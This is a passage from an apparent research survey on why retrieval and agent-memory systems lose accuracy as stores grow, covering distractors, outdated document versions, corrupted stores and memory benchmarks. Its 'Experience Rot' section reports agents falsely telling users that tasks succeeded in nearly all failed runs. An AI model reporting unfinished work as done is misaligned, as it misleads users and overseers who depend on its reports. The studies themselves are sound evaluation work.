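To see whether the pattern extends beyond Wyoming, Subedi and colleagues collected documents from the transport departments of California, Colorado, Florida, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas. They had no test questions for those archives, so they used every chunk as a query and counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours came from other categories. Across 65 categories in the seven states, chunks in smaller categories had more of these neighbours, with a rank correlation of −0.62. The correlation ranged from −0.95 in Colorado to −0.10 in California, which publishes its specifications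 in very large volumes. Dividing California's archive by section changed its correlation to −0.85.

This replicates the link between category size and dilution, but the growth experiment was not repeated for the other six states. Some of the correlation is also due to arithmetic. Even if the vectors carried no meaning, neighbours would come from each category in proportion to its size, so the smallest categories would have the most neighbours from other categories. The finding is still indirectly relevant to growth, because a manual that stays the same length becomes a proportionally smaller category as the archive around it grows.

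### Agents that search in several steps

An agent that can search again may recover from a bad first result. BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions over about 100,000 web documents, can be used to test how much searching again helps.

*A New Role for Relevance* (2026) added 900,000 long web pages to this collection and put the same 100 questions to agents running on GPT-5.4-mini. RISE-BM25, which uses BM25 to select a subset of documents and then explores it with shell commands, fell from 77 to 69 percent correct. RARG, which ranks documents by embedding and runs text searches through the top 10,000 in ranked order, fell from 80 to 78 percent. RARG++, which also reorders the matching excerpts, fell from 84 to 79 percent. The corpus grew exactly tenfold, so these are already losses per tenfold. Each question counts for a full percentage point, so the smaller losses are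 hard to distinguish from chance.

RARG failed in the text searches within its shortlist, not in ranking. The shortlist of 10,000 documents held 95 to 97 percent of the gold documents at both corpus sizes, so recall measured there would have looked almost perfect. But the searches reached far fewer of those documents in the larger corpus, because long pages contain more accidental matches for any given word and each search showed the agent at most 30 matches.

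RISE's developers had instead reported that accuracy held steady or rose as the corpus grew. *A New Role for Relevance* suggests that the length of the added pages explains the disagreement. That is plausible, but no one has directly compared the two sets of added pages with everything else held constant.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DR-DCI*, enlarged the collection further, to ten million documents, by adding random web pages, and again used 100 questions. An agent that searched the raw files directly became unworkable because its commands slowed down and timed out. Lu and colleagues' own agent, which pulls ranked documents into a small working folder before examining them, lost accuracy gradually as the collection grew. BM25 also remained usable but did substantially worse than that agent.

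Direct file search can still be very accurate at 100,000 documents. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 80 percent of all 830 questions with shell commands and 69 percent with a dense retriever. With the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, an agent using shell commands scored 73 percent on 100 questions, and one using BM25 scored 32 percent. But Wang and colleagues' file-searching agent had already lost its lead over BM25 at about 7,000 documents. The tests used different models, tools and questions, so there is no general corpus size at which ranked search overtakes file search. The cost of direct search does commonly rise with corpus size, and *Beyond Semantic Similarity* reports a rapid rise as the collection grew beyond 100,000 documents.

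### Systems that level off

Some systems seem to lose little or no accuracy as the corpus grows. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) merged several public benchmarks into one collection and enlarged it from about 5,000 to 200,000 documents from the same subject areas. Of the four complete retrieval pipelines it compared, the two simpler ones declined steadily on nDCG@10, while the two more elaborate ones stayed roughly flat.

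A pipeline called Standard led at 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but one called Balanced led from 25,000 onwards and was 13.7 percent ahead at 200,000. Levy and colleagues ran each size three times, and only the gap at 200,000 was clearly larger than chance would produce.

Levy and colleagues also measured faithfulness, the extent to which the retrieved text supports the claims in an answer. It showed no lasting decline. In the three pipelines designed for quality, it peaked at around 50,000 documents, dipped at 100,000 and then recovered. They suggest that a larger collection contains more overlapping material, which can support an answer even when the gold document has dropped out of the results. But an answer can also be fully supported by the wrong document. Across their matched configurations, faithfulness and ranking quality were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01).

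Accuracy also levelled off in *GRACE* (Yi, Minot and Lee, 2026). The system breaks documents into individual claims and retrieves the 20 that best match a question. Its accuracy on questions about long articles and stories was 52.2 percent when the store held only the right document and 47.2 percent when it held five. With 50 documents, accuracy was still less than 6 points below the one-document result.

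This is weak evidence that growth does little harm, because the system's accuracy had little room to fall. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 56.2 percent when Yi and colleagues gave it only the opening section of each article, so retrieval from a one-document store helped less than roughly the first thousand words would have. A score of 47 percent may be close to what the model can manage with little useful evidence, and a score near that floor stays flat however large the store becomes.

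*M-RAG* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence of a real difference between designs. The test began with an index holding only the right document, then added others from the same benchmark. Answers were scored by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. With ordinary 128-token chunks, the score fell from 0.131 to 0.072, a drop of 45 percent. With M-RAG, in which the retriever searches short descriptions that a language model has written in advance, it fell from 0.151 to 0.134, a drop of 11 percent. Both scores were low from the start, so neither system answered these questions well at any index size.

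### When a larger corpus raises accuracy

In all of these tests, the store held the answers from the start, so added documents could do little except compete with the ones containing the answers. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested a case where growth also adds answers in *Less LLM, More Documents*. They divided 264 million web pages into 12 parts of about 22 million pages each and added the parts to the searchable store one at a time. Each part was a roughly random selection, so useful pages increased along with useless ones.

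They asked general-knowledge questions from three public benchmarks and used five sizes of the Qwen3 model as readers. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries.

| Searchable pages | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 23.7 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 32.5 |
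| 44 million | 28.3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| 110 million | 30.2 | 34.4 | 35.4 | 37.1 |
| 264 million | 31.3 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |

Every model was more accurate with a larger corpus. With twice as many documents, the 4-billion-parameter model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using the original corpus. Most of the improvement came by the time the corpus reached five times its original size, and adding more documents after that made little difference.

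Ning and colleagues also looked for the cause. As the corpus grew, it became more likely that at least one of the eight chunks given to the reader contained the answer, which is P(found) in the accuracy equation. The ratio of the readers' success rate to that likelihood, which corresponds to P(correct | found), barely changed.

The quality of the additions also mattered. When Ning and colleagues added the 12 parts in reverse order, so some of the more popular pages came later, scores were somewhat lower but followed the same overall pattern.

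A company archive may not benefit in this way, because many questions about it have only one correct source. Ning and colleagues advise caution about extending their results to enterprise collections, whose contents a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

### What decides whether growth helps

The rates per tenfold growth now range from a clear loss to a clear gain.

| Test | Measure | Added documents | Change per tenfold |
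|---|---|---|---|
| Subedi and colleagues, dense retrieval | Recall at 10 | The rest of a public archive | −17 |
| Wang and colleagues, dense retrieval | Answer score | Other documents from the same company | −11 |
| Wang and colleagues, BM25 | Answer score | Other documents from the same company | −9 |
| *A New Role for Relevance*, RISE-BM25 | Correct answers | Long web pages | −8 |
| Yi and colleagues | Correct answers, four options | Other articles and stories | About −3 |
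| Ning and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter reader | Exact match | Web pages, some containing answers | +6 |

The measures differ, so only the broad pattern means anything. The one gain comes from the test in which growth supplied new answers.

Both effects can operate in the same store. Let A be the share of users' questions that the store can answer, and C the share of those that the agent gets right. If the agent answers every other question wrongly, overall accuracy is A × C. Suppose a store grows tenfold and C falls from 75 to 66 percent, the rate that Wang and colleagues found for BM25. If the new documents raise A from 60 to 80 percent, overall accuracy rises from 45 to 53 percent. If they raise A only from 95 to 97 percent, overall accuracy falls from 71 to 64 percent. For overall accuracy to stay the same, A has to rise by about 14 percent of its starting value, for example from 60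 to 68 percent.

Even in the favourable case, where average accuracy improves, the agent has become worse at the questions it could answer before. Customers who ask about old products get wrong answers more often, but the average rises because the agent can now answer questions about new products. Questions about old and new products therefore need separate scores.

C falls further when the added documents resemble the gold documents, as the near misses in the patent corpora showed. The company archive test probably understates this effect, because its traps were there from the start and had already lowered the first score. In a live archive, every revised policy and every product that resembles an older one adds new traps.

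Additions that contradict the gold document are the hardest to assess from these experiments. A web page about gardening can push the current refund policy out of the top five, but last year's policy can also mislead a reader about the refund limit. The filing noise in the company archive includes outdated near-copies, but Wang and colleagues added them in proportion with everything else, so their results do not show how much of the loss those copies caused. None of the growth tests increases the number of contradictory documents while holding the rest of the corpus constant. A rate measured with unrelated additions may therefore underestimate the accuracy loss in a store that grows mainly through new versions of the same documents.

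## How distractors mislead a model that has the right document

Distractors can make a reader answer wrongly even when the gold document is in its prompt. In the accuracy equation, they lower P(correct | found) by an amount that depends heavily on the kind of distractor.

### Four kinds of distractor

Suppose a customer asks for the refund limit on a business-class fare, and the current policy sets it at $500.

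| Kind of distractor | Example | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | A memo about parking permits | It mostly just makes the prompt longer |
| Same topic, no answer | A guide to filling in the refund form | It shares the question's vocabulary |
| Near-duplicate with a wrong value | The economy-class policy, with a $200 limit | It looks like an answer, and only one detail rules it out |
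| Outdated version | Last year's business-class policy, with a $400 limit | It used to be correct, and nothing in it may show that it has expired |

*Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) uses test distractors that copy the correct document but change a date, place, version or number. Other distractors make a wrong claim but have a later date than the correct document, so a model that always trusts the newest document would choose them.

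As a store grows, different kinds of distractors reach the prompt. If a pilot store has only one document about refunds, the rest of the top k results for a refund question may be unrelated to it. In a larger store, documents that resemble the question take those places, even if most of the added documents are unrelated. A better retriever does not necessarily help. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites earlier research in which irrelevant passages from strong retrievers caused more mistakes than those from weak ones.

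Outdated versions build up wherever documents change often. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) counted an average of 4.02 versions per article in French tax law, and 94 versions of the article on tax-exempt income. A store that indexed them all would have more than 90 outdated candidates for a question about that article. This can happen by accident when a retrieval system indexes everything in storage, including the version history. *ContextNest* (2026) describes how such a system can return old versions alongside current ones.

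### Unrelated text and text on the same topic

Early research on irrelevant context gave mixed results. Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that irrelevant text easily distracted models solving arithmetic problems, but Cuconasu and colleagues found in 2024 that irrelevant documents could improve answers if they were in the right positions (both as described in *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du, 2026).

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a distractor's topic from the effect of its length, using 270 questions about long documents such as manuals and financial reports. The model received the source document alone or with two or four others. The added documents were either on the same topic and checked to make sure they did not contain the answer, or random documents of similar length. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

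| Reader | Source alone | With four random documents | With four same-topic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Same-topic distractors lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 5.6 points, compared with 1.5 for random ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score barely changed. Luo and colleagues ran each test once, and the difference between the two kinds of distractor was clearest for GPT-5 mini, so topic had a real but modest effect here.

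A small share of same-topic passages may cause most of the performance loss. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept prompt length fixed and gradually replaced weak distractors with same-topic passages. In one test with 128,000-token prompts, 58 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's total performance loss had occurred by the time same-topic passages made up a tenth of the distractors.

Their explanation rests on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each token in the prompt. The weights add up to one, so attention to a distractor comes at the expense of the gold document. Each token's weight is proportional to e raised to its score. In the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that locate information, same-topic tokens scored on average 5.83 higher than tokens of meaningless filler, which gives them about 340 times the weight. If same-topic text makes up a share p of the distractors in a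 long prompt, the attention left for the gold document, relative to a prompt with only filler, is roughly

1 / (1 + 339p)

This is 3 percent at p = 0.1 and 0.3 percent at p = 1, so the first tenth accounts for nearly all the reduction. Accuracy falls much less than attention does. The ratio of 340 would also probably be smaller if the comparison used ordinary unrelated documents, because the filler was repeated sentences such as "The grass is green."

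Near-duplicates can be far more harmful. A small test in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) put 50 distractors in every prompt and varied how many were copies of the evidence sentence with its number changed. All 15 answers were correct with no copies, one or two were correct with several, and none were correct with 50. Fifteen trials per setting are enough to show the steep drop but not its exact shape.

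### More documents in a prompt of the same length

Adding documents normally makes the prompt longer, and long prompts can themselves lower accuracy. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the prompt length constant. They used questions that require facts from two to four Wikipedia paragraphs, supplied among 10 or 20 paragraphs in total. They removed distractor paragraphs in steps and lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same Wikipedia articles, keeping the necessary facts in about the same positions.

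Most models, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, did better with fewer documents. Their scores improved by 5 to 10 percent on one set of questions and by 10 to 20 percent on the other. Qwen2.5 performed about equally well with any number of documents. Prompts with fewer documents were padded with distracting text from articles already in the prompt, so length cannot explain the whole loss. The test therefore compares many short sources with a few long ones. A growing store may push prompts towards many short sources, where most models scored lower, because five chunks that once came from a single manual may now come from five different documents.

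### An outdated version beside the current one

Poikarayil and colleagues also isolated the effect of a single outdated statement, using the 455-statement history that the reader did poorly on. For each of the 74 questions in that history whose answers had changed, they gave the reader two prompts with four statements each. One prompt contained the current statement and three unrelated ones. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated version. Both prompts included the rule that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

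| Reader | Current statement and three unrelated | Outdated version replaces one unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

Across the two models, the swap turned 50 correct answers into wrong ones, and all 50 gave the outdated value. Poikarayil and colleagues also varied how much evidence the retriever passed on from the full history. Raising the limit from 64 tokens (about 4 statements) to 512 (about 34) lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45 to 32 percent. The lower limit already let in both the current statement and any outdated version, so the extra statements made an existing conflict harder to resolve. In the longer history of 2,310 statements, the same increase lowered accuracy from 69 to 58 percent.

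Many of the outdated statements matched what the models had learned in training, which gave them an advantage. That alone does not explain the errors, because both models followed the current statement and named Oderzo as the capital of Australia when the outdated statement naming Canberra was absent. But a company's old refund limit would have no such support from training, so the drop might be smaller in a private archive.

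In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) found a smaller loss with 130 facts drawn from real software fixes. A small model answered 95.4 percent of questions correctly when it saw only the current value. Accuracy fell to 84.6 percent when the text also gave the old value, even though it was marked as old ("was A; is now B"). Yadav's company sells memory software, and each test ran only once. The problem also occurs in agent memory. In one case reported in *StaleBench* (2026), the current value was among the top five results 92 percent of the time, but only 72 percent of answers were correct.

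Telling the model that it may abstain reduces silent errors, but can also reduce correct answers. An earlier prompt from Poikarayil and colleagues encouraged Qwen2.5-7B to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure. With the outdated statement present, the model gave 27 outdated answers instead of 41, but only 9 correct answers instead of 33. Even without the outdated statement, it abstained on 34 of the 74 questions.

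### Stores with corrupted documents

Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of errors. They turned 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles and had a language model write 12 corrupted versions of each. The originals and corrupted versions made a store of 182,546 documents. Some corrupted versions presented a wrong option as the correct answer. Others asserted a wrong answer that contradicted what a model was likely to know, contained a mistyped number, or replaced useful content with filler on the same topic.

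Five models then answered 700 of the questions using the top five results. In each of the four corruption rows below, the retriever could return only documents with that type of corruption, so the clean article was never in the prompt. These rows average over three severity levels. In the "whole store" row, the retriever could return any version, and about 79 percent of the chunks it returned were corrupted.

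| Documents available | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean only | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Wrong answer | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Contradiction | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Mistyped number | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
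| Filler | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Whole store | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

The five models scored almost the same with clean documents, but their scores ranged from 27 to 75 percent when the documents contained wrong answers. A model's own knowledge did not predict how well it would resist the wrong answers. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 without any documents, but 45 points lower with documents that contained wrong answers.

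The filler row is weak evidence that same-topic documents without the answer are harmless. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3 percent with no documents and 94.0 percent with filler, so the filler documents must often have revealed the answer.

The whole-store row most closely resembles a neglected archive, where both good and bad versions of a document can end up in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with this store than with no documents. Real archives are rarely this corrupted, but only half of the corrupted versions asserted a wrong answer. A Claude model wrote the corrupted versions, which may have affected how the two Claude models in the test handled them.

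### Choosing how many results to pass on

An operator has to decide how many results the reader receives. Raising k gives the gold document more chances to reach the prompt, so recall rises or stays the same. But most of the extra results are distractors, which can lower the reader's accuracy. If the reader never answers correctly without the gold document, then

accuracy = recall at k × P(correct | found)

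Suppose two large stores have the same recall, but one grew by adding unrelated documents and the other by adding new versions of existing documents.

| k | Recall | Reader accuracy, unrelated additions | Overall | Reader accuracy, new versions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 48% | 95% | 48% |
| 5 | 70% | 92% | 64% | 75% | 53% |
| 20 | 85% | 88% | 75% | 55% | 47% |

Retrieving twenty results works best in the store with unrelated additions, while retrieving five works best in the store with new versions. Going from five to twenty multiplies recall by 85/70, so it helps only if the reader's accuracy falls by less than about 18 percent of its starting value. Accuracy falls by 4 percent in the store with unrelated additions and by 27 percent in the store with new versions. Choosing by recall alone would mean retrieving twenty results in both.

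*Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) tested Flan-T5-XL, an older and fairly small model. Adding one distractor to the two passages needed to answer a question lowered answer quality by more than 26 percent. But giving the model only as many top-ranked passages as each question needed, instead of always five, reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 14.1 to 12.8 percent, because the necessary passages often ranked too low to be included.

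Gao and colleagues advise developers to prioritise precision over recall, but their prompts always contained the gold passage, so their experiments could not test what happens when it is missing. The best number of passages to retrieve, k, depends on the retriever, the reader and the store, so a value that worked in a pilot may be wrong after the store has grown. k may need to be larger if the gold passage now ranks lower, or smaller if there are more misleading passages close to it.

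### How much stronger models help

Newer and larger models often resist distractors better. An outdated statement lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 12 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 55, even though Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode was switched off. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro whole lists of up to 18,332 statements from the same benchmark. It scored 90 percent on questions that asked for a single fact and 60 percent on questions that combined several facts, though about 15 percent of the combined questions had reference answers that relied on overwritten statements.

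A retrieval agent running on the smaller GPT-4o mini did much worse on the same benchmark. The top ten chunks contained every necessary statement for 496 of 800 questions, but the agent answered only 262 of those correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not examine the agent's reasoning, so the cause is unclear.

Reasoning models are not reliably more robust to distractors. DeepSeek R1, which works through a problem before answering, lost about 50 points when documents gave wrong answers, roughly as much as Claude Sonnet 4. In *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the retrieval benchmark MultiHop-RAG fell from 84 to 33 percent when the researchers added a misleading document written for each question. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77 to 72 percent. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy declined as models spent more tokens reasoning about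 prompts with distractors. Giving the models tools helped on problems without distractors but hurt on problems with them. Documents written to mislead are a harsher test than most archives, though a near-duplicate can be just as confusing by accident.

Some apparent reading errors in strong models may be retrieval errors. In *ChronoDossier* (2026), models from the GPT and Claude Sonnet families answered questions about profiles of people, using three retrieved passages. They scored 26 and 34 points lower on 10,000-word profiles than on 1,000-word ones, although the passages always included the right phase of the person's life. With the whole profile in the prompt, the drop was only 4 points. The models could evidently handle the longer text, so the passages may have left out details needed to answer the questions.

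Even recent models still struggle to choose the right version of a document. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested nine of them on customs documents and found persistent failures on questions that depended on which version was in force. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested prompts that contained only the outdated document. GPT-5.5 had answered 83 medical questions correctly from its own knowledge, but changed 74 of those answers to wrong ones when given one outdated document.

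Larger models did much better if the prompt showed when the old guidance had stopped applying. In 50 cases, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current one every time it had that information. Dates alone made little difference. An old policy rarely shows when a later one will replace it, so somebody has to add that information to the store.

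## What happens as an agent's own memory accumulates

People choose what goes into a document archive, and a document stays the same until somebody edits it. An agent that keeps a memory chooses what to write down, usually before anyone knows which details will matter. It may rewrite its notes many times, and it later acts on notes that nobody else has checked.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues describe one such case in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. In an early session, a simulated user mentioned once that they were loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence. The agent, running on GPT-4o mini, recorded VelvetEssence in its notebook as the user's preferred store. Soon afterwards, the user mentioned that a neighbour liked MoonAura cosmetics. From session 12 to 20, the agent named MoonAura as the user's favourite cosmetics brand, although its notebook still contained the VelvetEssence note. After session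 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. At the next two checks, the agent said it did not know. By session 35, the notebook held new notes about other people's brands, and the agent confidently named a colleague's favourite, then a college roommate's.

### Write, store, retrieve, use

Some memory systems save every conversation word for word, while others extract short facts or rewrite a running summary. Extraction can introduce small errors. For example, a system called Mem0 stored the note "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was.

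None of the systems that *Agent Memory* (2026) compared removes old entries by default, so their stores keep growing. Retrieval time stayed nearly flat as the stores grew, so users would not notice the growth from slower answers. In systems that process new entries slowly, a question can arrive before the last session's notes are in the store.

Retrieval usually works as it does for documents, though some systems skip it and put the whole memory in the prompt. The model then uses what it receives to answer or act.

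For memory, the P(found) term in the accuracy equation therefore has two parts:

P(found) = P(kept) × P(retrieved | kept)

In a document archive, P(kept) is 1 unless somebody deletes the document. When an agent keeps rewriting its memory, small losses compound. If each rewrite preserves a given fact 98 percent of the time, the fact has a 43 percent chance of surviving 42 rewrites.

### How AgingBench simulates a long deployment

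Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, AgingBench, to measure these losses separately. Its main test runs for 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens of conversation, and includes questions for the agent at ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50. Longer runs last 200 sessions and about 444,000 tokens. The six scenarios include a researcher's assistant, a project manager's record of decisions and a personal assistant that tracks budgets and diet.

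In the main test, a generator plants 12 facts about the user in the first eight sessions, such as a library membership number. For each fact, it later adds 12 competing facts, such as an uncle's membership number, and six remarks on the same topic that state no value. It also plants details that change repeatedly, such as where the user works. A program scores each answer against the known one. A strong model that received the whole history answered 99 percent of the questions correctly, which shows that they are fair.

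AgingBench defines a loss for each of its four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Writing or rewriting drops a fact | Share of facts no longer in memory at session 50 |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out a fact that is still stored | Drop in accuracy from session 8 to session 50 on facts still in memory |
| Revision | The agent gives a superseded value | Share of changed details for which the agent gives a version other than the current one at session 50 |
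| Maintenance | An operation on the agent destroys stored facts | Extra share of stored facts lost, compared with an identical run without the operation |

The maintenance operation in the main test replaces the model that writes the memory at session 30.

### What the ten memory systems lost

Of the ten systems, two search an index of past exchanges, three put the whole memory in the prompt, and five use a model to turn conversations into entries, which they then search. The table shows the losses for seven of the ten, in percent, with GPT-6 Luna as the model. In the maintenance column, the older GPT-4o mini writes the memory instead.

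| System | What it keeps | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Every exchange | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| MemoryOS | Exchanges, topic summaries and a user profile | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |
| SimpleMem | Extracted facts | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Self-managed | A notebook that the model edits | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summarize | A summary rewritten after every session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
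| Consolidating | The latest session and a summary of older ones | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts but often give outdated values. The consolidating memory rarely gave an outdated value, but it lost nearly every fact that never changed.

Whether a summary keeps a fact depends partly on where the fact appears in the text. In one summary, the line about the brand VelvetEssence was 40 percent of the way through at session 8 and 93 percent at session 30. The next rewrites all ran over their word limit, so the software trimmed them from the end, and the brand was gone by session 35.

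No system had the lowest loss on all four mechanisms, but this matters less with a good enough model. Running on Claude Haiku 5.5, the self-managed notebook lost at most 4 percent on any mechanism, and SimpleMem lost at most 6 percent. On GPT-4o mini, the same notebook design lost 76 percent of its facts.

A stronger model helps most when it also writes the memory. In Naive RAG, the model only reads what the search returns, and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 69 percent of fact questions correctly at session 50, compared with 97 percent when it had the full history in its prompt. Upgrading the model can also do harm. When Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 in a system with a consolidating memory, the memory lost a further 64 percent of its early facts.

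Naive RAG shows interference most clearly, because it keeps every exchange and the facts never change. With GPT-4o mini, its accuracy on facts fell from 95 percent at session 8 to 58 percent at session 50. As competing facts accumulated, the agent rarely abstained and increasingly gave another person's value, so most of the new errors were silent. The prompt required only a name or a number, which discouraged abstention, and an agent with freer instructions might say it didn't know more often.

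Some questions require the agent to work through a detail's whole history. In the 200-session runs, GPT-6 Luna with Naive RAG gave a detail's current value 97 percent of the time when the detail had gone through 6 versions, but 32 percent of the time when it had gone through 30. With the full history in the prompt, the model still gave the current value 83 percent of the time after 30 versions, but it correctly counted the versions only 6 percent of the time.

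Reliability fell faster in the main test than it would in many deployments, because Zhu and colleagues packed the competing material of 200 sessions into 50. The histories were also synthetic, and nobody has yet checked the loss rates against a live deployment.

### Remembering a value during a task

The main test consists of direct questions, such as who the user's nutritionist is. In practice, a user is more likely to ask the agent to draft an email to "my nutritionist" without giving the name. When Zhu and colleagues reworded their questions as requests like this, accuracy fell across the memory systems and scenarios they tested.

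Agents that search their memory probably do worse on indirect requests than on direct questions because an indirect request gives them less to search with, so rival entries outrank the right one more easily. When the whole memory was in the prompt, the value was often still there, but the model missed it while writing the draft. Most failed replies still looked like finished drafts, but they left a blank for the name, omitted it or used another person's. Only a minority asked the user. An agent's score on direct questions is therefore a rough upper limit on how reliably it will use its memory at work.

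### Repeated and conflicting entries

In AgingBench's main test, the history gets longer and the number of competing memories grows at the same time, so the test cannot show which causes the harm. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*. They used 50 travel-planning cases in which a traveller's preference had changed and measured how often the agent adopted the new preference. The agent always received the top three memories.

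They first enlarged the memory from 3 entries to 135 by adding harmless history. On average, the agent adopted the new preference 51 percent of the time with the smallest memory and 45.5 percent with the largest, though the rate rose and fell in between. The overall drop came from dense retrieval, which fell from 50 to 38 percent, while BM25 went from 52 to 53 percent.

In a second test, the number of added memories stayed the same and only their content varied. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent adopted the new preference.

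| Eight added memories | BM25 | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 84 |
| Neutral, in similar wording | 84 | 80 |
| Unrelated | 82 | 66 |
| Repeats of the old preference | 50 | 38 |
| Conflicting values for the same preference | 34 | 40 |

With BM25, unrelated memories barely changed the score, while conflicting ones lowered it by 50 percentage points. Two repeats of the old preference were enough to bring the score down to 50 percent, and six more made no further difference. With dense retrieval, more repeats did lower the score further, from 58 percent after two to 40 percent after four and 38 percent after eight. Each case counts for two points, so only the large gaps are reliable.

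When conflicting memories were present, BM25 put the right memory in the top three in only 17 of 50 cases, but the agent answered all 17 correctly. Dense retrieval found the right memory in 27 cases, but the agent got 7 of those wrong. Conflicting entries can therefore lower both P(retrieved | kept) and P(correct | found).

Ding and colleagues also tested the reverse situation, in which the traveller makes a one-off exception and the agent should keep the standing preference. Repeats of the old preference did no harm in this case. They appear to make an agent slow to accept change, which is a serious problem only when the traveller's preference has changed.

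On cases from four other benchmarks, accumulating old values for the same detail lowered BM25's score by 72 to 94 points and dense retrieval's by only 4 to 12. The damage from conflicting entries therefore depends heavily on the retriever and the data. Agents using BM25 accepted a false memory 2 percent of the time when it was merely recent, and 26 percent when it was worded like an authoritative correction.

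### When past experience goes out of date

A memory can also become wrong because the world has changed, even if no other entry conflicts with it. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this by silently changing one detail in small calendar, task and mail services. In one test, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had scheduled an event before the change wrote "attendees" again, although the tool description in its prompt listed "guests". The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting without participants. The agent then told the user it had scheduled the event. An agent with no earlier experience used the right field.

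The table gives the success rates in percent for six models. Incomplete documentation gives the range of a value, such as a priority from 1 to 4, but not which end is highest.

| Agent's experience | Incomplete documentation | Complete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 88–100 |
| With the current version | 100 | 100 |
| With the earlier version | 23 | 26–49 |

Experience helped agents greatly while it remained valid, but agents with outdated experience did worse than agents with none. Agents with experience, whether current or outdated, searched the documentation before acting in at most 6 percent of runs. When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs.

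Agents with more outdated experience succeeded less often. Their success rate was 46 percent after one earlier task of the same kind, 33 percent after three and 26 percent after ten. The likely reason, as with the repeated travel preferences, is that each earlier success adds another example of the old method.

Keeping notes outside the conversation reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Compared with valid experience, outdated experience lowered performance by 53 points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent had saved it as a memory file, searchable notes or a reusable script. Between 60 and 73 percent of the memory files contained the old field or value.

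Xu and colleagues changed only one detail at a time. Real software updates often change several, and some of those changes cause visible errors, which an agent would notice more easily.

### When the gains outweigh the regressions

As with documents, average accuracy can rise while the agent gets worse at tasks it used to do well. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, therefore measure two rates. Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solves with memory. Regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it fails with memory. If b is the share of tasks that the agent solves without memory, then

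change in success rate = (1 − b) × Gain − b × Regression

Memory helps overall when Gain divided by Regression is greater than b / (1 − b), where b is the share of tasks the agent solves without memory. An agent that already solves 80 percent of its tasks needs four points of Gain to offset each point of Regression, while an agent that solves 25 percent needs only a third of a point.

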